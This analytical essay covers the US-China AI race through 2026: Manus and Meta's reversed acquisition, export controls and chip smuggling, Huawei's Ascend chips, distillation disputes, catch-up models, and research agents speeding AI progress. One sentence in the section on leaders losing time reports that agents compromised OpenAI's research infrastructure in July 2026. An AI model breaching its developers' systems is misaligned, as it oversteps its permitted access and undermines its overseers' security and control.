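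Some commentators instead dismissed R1 as Chinese propaganda. CSIS calls this "simply false", since researchers at American universities had reproduced some of DeepSeek's results.

### Manus, the second "DeepSeek moment"

In early March 2025, about six weeks after R1, a start-up called Butterfly Effect released a preview of Manus, an agent that could screen job applications, plan trips and analyse shares. A demonstration video went viral, and people rushed to get invitations. Semafor's *New AI agent unveiled in the latest win for China* (2025) reported that Manus was reinforcing fears of China eclipsing the United States. Schneider titled a *ChinaTalk* podcast episode about it "Manus: A DeepSeek Moment?"

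Comparing Manus to DeepSeek was misleading because DeepSeek had trained its own model and published the weights, while Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Its co-founder Ji Yichao confirmed this within days, according to *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead* (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025). Butterfly Effect's own contribution was mostly the scaffold, and it published neither code nor weights. One early user, a software developer in Bangalore who had tried hundreds of AI tools, said he had seen nothing like it, but others complained of crashes, slowness and factual errors. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product".

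Manus was therefore good evidence that a Chinese team could design an attractive agent, but it revealed little about Chinese models. In April 2026 it still relied on outside models such as Anthropic's, according to SiliconANGLE's *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of AI agent developer Manus* (2026).

Investors and governments still took Manus seriously. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million, according to Caixin's *AI Agents Trigger the Next Tech Battlefield in China* (2025). That summer Manus became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it in late December for around $2 billion.

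China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine Meta's acquisition of Manus. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)). Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the one-line order unexpected and linked it to concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

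Meta's completed purchase of Manus took months to undo. In June Meta shut Manus out of its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users to save their work because it would soon delete everything they had produced since the day of the purchase. On 8 October Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus will not start the listing process in Hong Kong before 2027.

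The dispute had not driven customers away. By June, Manus was reportedly earning at a rate of $500 million a year, up from $100 million when Meta bought it. Part of the underlying technology was American, so Beijing mainly kept Meta from getting the scaffold, the team and a fast-growing business. Other Chinese founders will have noticed that moving to Singapore did not protect the deal.

### Reactions in 2026

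In the spring of 2026, the debate over DeepSeek V4 was mostly technical and focused on whether the model was two or eight months behind American models. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 prompted a headline about a new "DeepSeek moment". Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, drew the strongest reaction of the three. Axios wrote that China had "just erased" the American lead, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described K3 as the latest Chinese model to rock financial markets.

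The political response was much harsher than in January 2025. Trump, who had welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper methods, now threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

Chow found that officials in Washington were surprised again and unsure what to do. They had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

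Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. His newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, which had just released one of the two models he based this on, and the article discloses this connection. His claim was true on one index, where K3 trailed by 1.2 to 1.6 months, or five to seven weeks. Other measures showed a gap two or three times as long.

| Date | Lead as people described it | Lead as measured |
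|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Three years or more (Chow, citing some experts) | No comparable figure |
| December 2023 | A couple of years (Raimondo) | 4 to 14 months at any time from 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| January 2025 | Months (Chow) | 130 days on R1's release (Raschka) |
| July 2026 | Weeks (Chow) | 95 days (Raschka) or 4.4 to 5.3 months (scaling01) |

The middle column is a rough guide to opinion, because it collects remarks by officials, experts and a journalist. DW, for example, says China was once up to five years behind, not three. Share prices have the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong, but Nvidia's share price reflects expected chip sales, which could rise even if China took the lead.

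### Why people keep being surprised

Journalists report the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI mainly when a Chinese developer releases a model that narrows it. Hardly anyone writes about the gap's slow growth between releases, so a reader who follows only the headlines will see a series of declines and expect the gap to close soon.

Secrecy in American laboratories made DeepSeek's release more surprising. Some of DeepSeek's techniques were new, but CSIS says American companies had already found others and kept them secret. When DeepSeek published its papers, outsiders could not tell which techniques were new, and DeepSeek got the credit for being the first to publish.

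Observers can also easily mistake low prices for a technical lead. DeepSeek charged 4 percent of what OpenAI charged for o1, but RAND warned that DeepSeek's profit margins might be thin. A company that wants customers quickly may even charge less than its costs. After K3's release, Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW that Chinese developers were building comparable models for a tenth of the cost and selling them for a tenth of the price. But on the office tasks in AA-Briefcase, K3 had cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

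The first benchmark scores usually come from the developer. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when Chow and DW reported on it, so nobody outside the company could run the model on their own machines. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, compared some Chinese models to pupils whose schools teach them to pass tests and who can get high marks without understanding the subject. That is a reasonable concern about any published score, but developers don't always oversell their models. DeepSeek, for example, made modest claims for V4.

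Real progress can also get little publicity. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was far more capable than R1. On software repair, it scored 56.2 percent to R1's 25.4 percent. CAISI found that K2 Thinking got only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 did.

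## How do Chinese developers stay close with less computing power?

Chinese developers have about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet in early December 2026 their best open-weight model was about three months behind. This is partly because American export controls have leaked. A larger reason is probably that a follower needs much less compute than the leader did to reach the same level, because methods improve quickly and the follower can copy the ones that worked.

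### American export controls from 2022 to 2026

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the export controls that the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022. They stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. They also covered chip-design software and chipmaking machines, and applied to chips made abroad with American technology, which in practice meant every advanced chip.

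The October 2023 update that restricted Nvidia's A800 and H800 also required exporters to notify the US government before selling certain chips just below the new limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. A later round of controls added 140 Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean entities to a trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

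Policy then swung back and forth. The departing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the new administration did start requiring licences for the H20, a weak chip Nvidia had designed for China. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for its H20 inventory.

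In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 does as much computing as an H100, and nearly seven times as much as an H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put the change into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, which is a loose cap for a chip that sells well there.

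### Renting and smuggling

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent access to one abroad. The speech-recognition company iFlyTek did this with Nvidia's A100s, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, which also reports that SenseTime was accused of buying banned parts through intermediaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance". In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS clearer power to regulate remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

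BIS acted before the bill became law. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) told exporters they needed licences for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was based. That still left foreign cloud companies free to buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence if the seller knows a data centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments.

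"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are just as fast, so a foreign data centre could no longer rent out such a cluster without a licence. A cluster just under the threshold could still have trained V3, but in about five months instead of two.

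The rule covers some obvious workarounds. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count as one, and a data centre built for other customers cannot switch to Chinese customers later. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

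The new rule does less about smuggling, which was already illegal. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, nearly nine times the power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of Chinese compute at the end of 2025. On 3 December 2026 senators publicly questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

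### What Huawei's chips can do

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said it already handled large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT. With an average input of 98,440 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, both fast enough for agents as well as chat.

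DeepSeek reports that each chip processes 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2 percent of that input was repeated text whose results the system had already stored. The chip computed only the remaining 2.8 percent, about 26,000 tokens a second. The larger figure is realistic for agents, which send the same text repeatedly, but it would be a poor guide to how fast the chip processes new documents.

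DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Ascend. Flash is also a line of smaller, cheaper models, and serving a finished model is easier than training one. Chinese brokers quoted by 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect Ascend chips to serve users, freeing Nvidia chips for developing new models. Meituan trained a competitive model, LongCat 2.0, without Nvidia chips, but the developers of the best Chinese models have not publicly reported doing the same.

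Software used to be as big an obstacle as speed. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) writes that developers had spent years tuning their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and had to redo much of that work if they moved to Ascend. DeepSeek has now done much of this work and released it for free. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips to DeepSeek, which cannot buy enough compute, and DeepSeek supplies the frontier models and engineering that Huawei lacks. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

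Huawei still makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia, and better software can only partly make up for that. The supply chain is also narrow. Akimitsu finds that one company does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory, so a good Chinese design can still be delayed in manufacturing.

### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks eight of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

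The saving is easy to estimate, because training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's, and the ratio of chip-hours was about the same. Using only some parameters for each token saves less memory than computing, since all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters still have to be stored where the chips can reach them quickly.

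DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and wrote its own software to cope with the H800's slowed data connection. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has said that Jensen Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice, but the story, in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), is second-hand.

American developers can use all of these techniques too, and on more chips. Within China, developers spread the gains by publishing their work. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on an architecture close to V3's, so it did not have to find one by trial and error. Such sharing partly offsets the waste of many companies training similar models separately. American laboratories publish much less, but competitors can still learn from their releases. OpenAI's o1-preview showed that reasoning models worked, and R1 followed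 four months later. If one research idea in ten works and all take the same computing power to test, a follower who knows which one succeeded needs a tenth of the computing power the leader used for testing.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs or judgments of a stronger one (the teacher). The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them. To train an agent this way, the developer would record whole sequences of tool calls. Companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of use.

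OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing the same to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and Anthropic, which favours tighter export controls, competes with all three companies.

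The Chinese government has called American accusations of theft baseless. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training data, which came from the web, contained text written by those models. The denial is plausible for R1's main innovation, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described doesn't need another model as a teacher. We can't infer from this what DeepSeek or anyone else did later.

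The best public evidence of how much distillation can help comes from DeepSeek. Its researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen-32B, a much smaller model than DeepSeek's R1, in two ways. With reinforcement learning alone, it scored 47.0 percent on a mathematics competition. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1, it scored 72.6 percent, close to R1's 79.8 percent.

Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are more than four times the 800,000 examples used in DeepSeek's experiment, so they could plausibly make a real difference. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of that number. But the experiment had easier conditions, because R1's full reasoning was available to copy and the student was a small model with a lot to learn. Nobody has published a comparable test for a model near the frontier. The student also stayed below its teacher, which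 suggests that distillation alone helps developers follow a leader more than overtake one.

### A simple model of the lag

Suppose the leader trains a model with r times the compute that the follower has, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower needs r / g^t times its own compute. It can train an equal model once g^t = r, which gives:

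t = ln r / ln g

Ho and colleagues estimate g by assuming that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b rises as methods improve. k can be measured by comparing models trained by the same recipe at different sizes, and it averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. With g = 6 and r = 5, the lag is 0.90 years, or about 11 months.

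Other values give very different lags, shown here in months.

| Leader's compute advantage (r) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 7 (about the ratio of national compute) | 21.3 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| 14 (Colossus 2 to Horinger) | 28.8 | 17.7 | 14.4 | 10.6 |

All these values of g are defensible. Ho and colleagues' own range runs from 1 to 50, and at 1 the follower would never catch up. They get 9 if they track the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable.

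Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in small experiments with public methods. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9-fold a year. The experiments used fairly easy tests and covered only pretraining, so they leave out the reinforcement learning behind recent agents.

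The measured lags are mostly shorter than 11 months. Epoch AI found an average of seven months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 52 days. With g = 6, a seven-month lag would mean the leader had only 2.8 times the follower's compute, and a 52-day lag would mean 1.3 times.

One reason is that the formula holds the follower's compute fixed. If that compute doubles every year, the lag becomes ln r / ln(2g), which is just under eight months for r = 5 and g = 6. The formula also ignores distillation, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data. And the leader may not put its whole compute advantage into one training run.

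Other errors make the formula too optimistic about the follower. It assumes that both sides have the same methods at the same time, although American laboratories keep theirs secret. It also assumes that an improvement helps every developer equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help more in larger training runs, so a developer with fewer chips would gain less from them. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient.

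### Training runs and research

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

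China has enough chips for a run of that size. At 40 percent of their top speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would finish 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. "Most" may leave out the best models, though. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese developer might need more compute for the same result.

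Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his other finding, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a laboratory with equal labour but five times the research compute would progress about twice as fast (5^0.45 ≈ 2.1).

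If Chinese developers depended on their own experiments, they should therefore have been falling further behind for years. Their lag in months has not grown that way, which suggests that much of what American laboratories learn reaches them within months. Limits on chips would slow China's own discoveries, but they do little to stop its developers from using discoveries made elsewhere.

### Do the controls work?

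Supporters of the controls argue that the effects are delayed. Chips last for years, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could buy legally until October 2023, so R1's success in January 2025 was a poor test of the rules in force by then. The shortage should get worse as old chips wear out and Nvidia's new ones improve faster than anything China can buy or make. There are signs that it already has. Shan and Patel say that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, and Z.ai's next model may be late because of American limits.

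However, any delayed effect of the controls should eventually show up in Chinese models, and their lag in months probably shortened in 2026. Supporters of the controls can reply that smuggling and foreign data centres kept Chinese developers supplied with computing power. The rule of November 2026 makes this easier to test. If it is well enforced and Chinese models are still about three months behind at the end of 2027, it will be hard to argue that the controls merely needed more time.

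Critics say China learned to do without American technology because of the controls. The United States blacklisted Huawei in May 2019. In September 2023 the company released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well past the 14/16-nanometre limit the controls were meant to enforce, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

Jin and colleagues looked for a similar effect in software by counting how often developers copied public language-model projects to work on them ("forking"). Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards ways of saving compute after October 2022. The timing suggests that American policy played a part, but the evidence is correlational, and Chinese developers had other reasons to turn to open models in those years,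 including DeepSeek's success.

Beijing wanted self-reliance well before the export controls of 2022. Jin and colleagues find this goal in the 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016. The controls added customers for Chinese chips. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to put its engineers to work on Huawei's Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Huawei now has a demanding user that improves its software for free.

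The export controls probably limit Chinese developers' compute now and help Huawei later. Which effect is larger depends largely on how many good chips Huawei can make. Loosening the controls partway is unattractive because selling H200s after years of restrictions gives Chinese laboratories more compute, while Huawei keeps the support it has already gained.

### China's own export controls

China has begun to restrict exports too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but would not need permission to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already published in papers or open-source releases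 is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, and the ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. But Beijing could still refuse a licence. The government needed a special order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus after the deal had closed. With a list like this, it could block a similar transfer beforehand, or keep a model in China if the model were good enough to justify it.

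## How could one country leap ahead in agents, and how fast could the other follow?

A country could leap ahead in agents by finding a new training method, building a better scaffold, using its agents to speed up AI research, or running many more agents than its rival. So far, rivals have copied new methods and scaffolds within a few days to about eight months. A lead in research speed could last longer, but probably only if the leader develops new agents faster than the follower can copy the old ones. A lead in the number of agents depends on chips, and the United States already has most of them.

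### A new training method

DeepSeek took 130 days to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google released early reasoning models in between, the first of them in November, so OpenAI was alone in offering one for only about two months. R1 also matched the finished version of o1 on several tests. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists DeepSeek's published results, which include 79.8 percent against o1's 79.2 on a mathematics competition and 49.2 against 48.9 on software repair. CAISI later measured only about half that software score for R1, so the result depends heavily on the test set-up. With R1, DeepSeek had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning ability, but probably not the skills an agent needs.

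Agentic coding took longer to copy. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) dates its turning point to November 2025, after which long agent tasks came to dominate the traffic that AI companies serve. scaling01 sees a possible break in the capability trend that month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 just below Opus 4.5 in April 2026, five months later. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was about as good at coding as the leading American models, on 16 July, nearly eight months after Opus 4.5.

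The later date is probably the better measure of when Chinese models matched American ones in practical work. SemiAnalysis writes that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. These dates don't fit SemiAnalysis's finding that catching up takes half as long in each new era. The measured catch-up time depends on which models mark the start and the finish.

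An American laboratory that finds the next method can therefore expect a lead of a few months. According to scaling01, neither reasoning nor the agentic advance came from making models larger, which helps explain why developers with fewer chips could follow.

A Chinese laboratory could also find the next method, but it would probably lose its lead faster. Chinese developers usually publish their methods and weights, and American companies could apply a published method immediately with far more compute. To keep the lead, the Chinese laboratory would have to become as secretive as its American rivals. Huang Ping doubts that China is innovating fast enough, and writes that it has not matched the American pace in some of the most advanced AI technologies.

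### A better scaffold

Butterfly Effect showed its agent Manus in early March 2025, and within days programmers had put a free imitation called OpenManus online. A rough imitation was easy because Manus ran on Claude and Qwen, which other companies could also use. There is no good measurement of when a rival first worked as well as Manus, so a few days is only a lower limit on how long it took to catch up.

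| Advance | First release | Follower | Time to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | About 2 months to the first early rivals, 130 days to match |
| General-purpose agent product | Manus, March 2025 | OpenManus, March 2025 | Days for a rough imitation, unknown for equal quality |
| Agentic coding | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | DeepSeek V4, April 2026; Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 5 months to come close, nearly 8 to match |

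China could overtake the United States in scaffolds fairly easily, and in March 2025 some people thought it had. But a Chinese scaffold that needs an American model gives China little independence, because the American company can cut off access. An American lead in scaffolds is hard to keep because Chinese developers can run their own models inside American scaffolds, as Z.ai has done with GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

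A lead in scaffolding would last longer if the developer also trained its model to work in that scaffold. A rival could then copy the software in a week but still need months to train a model to use it equally well. Customers may also stay with the original product, and Manus's fast-growing revenue is some evidence of this.

### What speeds up copying, and what slows it

Open weights remove the delay for the model itself. If a Chinese developer published the weights of the world's best agent model, American companies could run it the same day. A paper takes longer to use because readers have to rebuild the training software and find the chips, but it saves them the time the authors spent on ideas that failed.

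People carry some of that knowledge when they move, as DeepSeek's researchers who returned from American institutions may have done. Nobody has measured how many months this saves. Theft could save more time. A thief who took a model's weights would have a finished model immediately but still wouldn't know how to train the next one. Stolen training software would take longer to exploit but would stay useful for longer.

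Distillation works only if the follower can use the leader's model. The blogger scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in benchmark scores and found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025, despite using less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for popular tests, luck, or the advantage of knowing which direction to take. scaling01 had also picked the two Chinese laboratories with the fastest progress, so the pattern is weak evidence.

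American companies can slow copying by revealing less. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture, training data or methods, and at first it gave access only to selected partners (*Behold Mythos!* (2026)). The safeguards that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, also make it harder for a rival to collect good answers in biology and cybersecurity. But a company that holds a model back loses revenue from the customers who can't use it.

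A shortage of compute slows a follower even when it knows exactly what to do, and how much depends on how fast methods improve. Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters, according to scaling01, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If the rumour is true, a Chinese laboratory would need far more chips to train and run a full-size copy of Mythos than to train and run K3.

The leader can also lose time through its own accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Two weeks is a noticeable part of a lead of about three months.

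### How research agents could compound a lead

A laboratory's agents can help develop its next model. If they shorten that work, the next model arrives sooner and its agents are better, which shortens the work on the model after that. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, quotes Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way. Epoch AI describes the simplest version, in which AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

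Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to develop a generation of agents, and each generation makes research 1.3 times as fast. The next three generations would take 9.2, 7.1 and 5.5 months. But this assumes that every generation is equally hard to develop. If each one needs 1.3 times as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation takes 12 months. If each needs 1.5 times as much, each generation takes longer than the last, even though the agents keep improving.

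A rival that copies each generation three months after it appears is a quarter of a generation behind at first, when a generation takes 12 months. It is more than half a generation behind when a generation takes 5.5 months, and a whole generation behind when one takes three months. The lag stays at three months because the rival uses the copied agents in its own research and gets the same acceleration three months later. Compounding therefore makes a short lag matter more, but it lengthens the lag in months only if something also prevents copying.

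The most obvious way to stop the other country from catching up is to keep the best agents private. A laboratory could use several generations of agents for its own research before selling any of them, and outsiders would have no outputs to distill or product to imitate. American companies already keep their best agents private for months at a time.

China also has usable research agents, so its research may be speeding up too. In scaling01's comparison, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were both at the frontier in writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model. Every Chinese laboratory can use K3 for this because its weights are public.

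### How much AI research do agents do?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they describe. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high.

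By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure is probably well out of date, because OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

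People still direct much of the agents' work. They had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgment with 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had also been given the rest of the session, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time, so an agent with this record would be useful for second opinions but would not be a good replacement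 for the researcher.

Results on complete research projects are mixed. In one experiment, Anthropic tested how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not work as well on full-size models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended research on their own. It adds that they may be able to speed up the field without that ability.

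### From more code to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and agents help with nothing else. In a standard economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The main weakness is that agents may write longer code to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task. Dividing by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, and a more detailed version of the model then gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5.

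The laboratory as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs chips. If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, a 2.5-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55). Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates a smaller effect, in which a fourfold gain would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

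METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is compatible with these figures given the estimate's wide margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record and higher than expected from the trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They note that AI's contributions to research could be speeding up progress, but that the score is a single data point.

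A speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times is large but far from runaway growth. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters gave only an 18 percent chance that six years of AI progress would be squeezed into two in the next few years, even if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

### The compute objection

The strongest reason to doubt an explosive speed-up is the limited supply of chips. Agents can write code for a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each experiment can run only when chips are available. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

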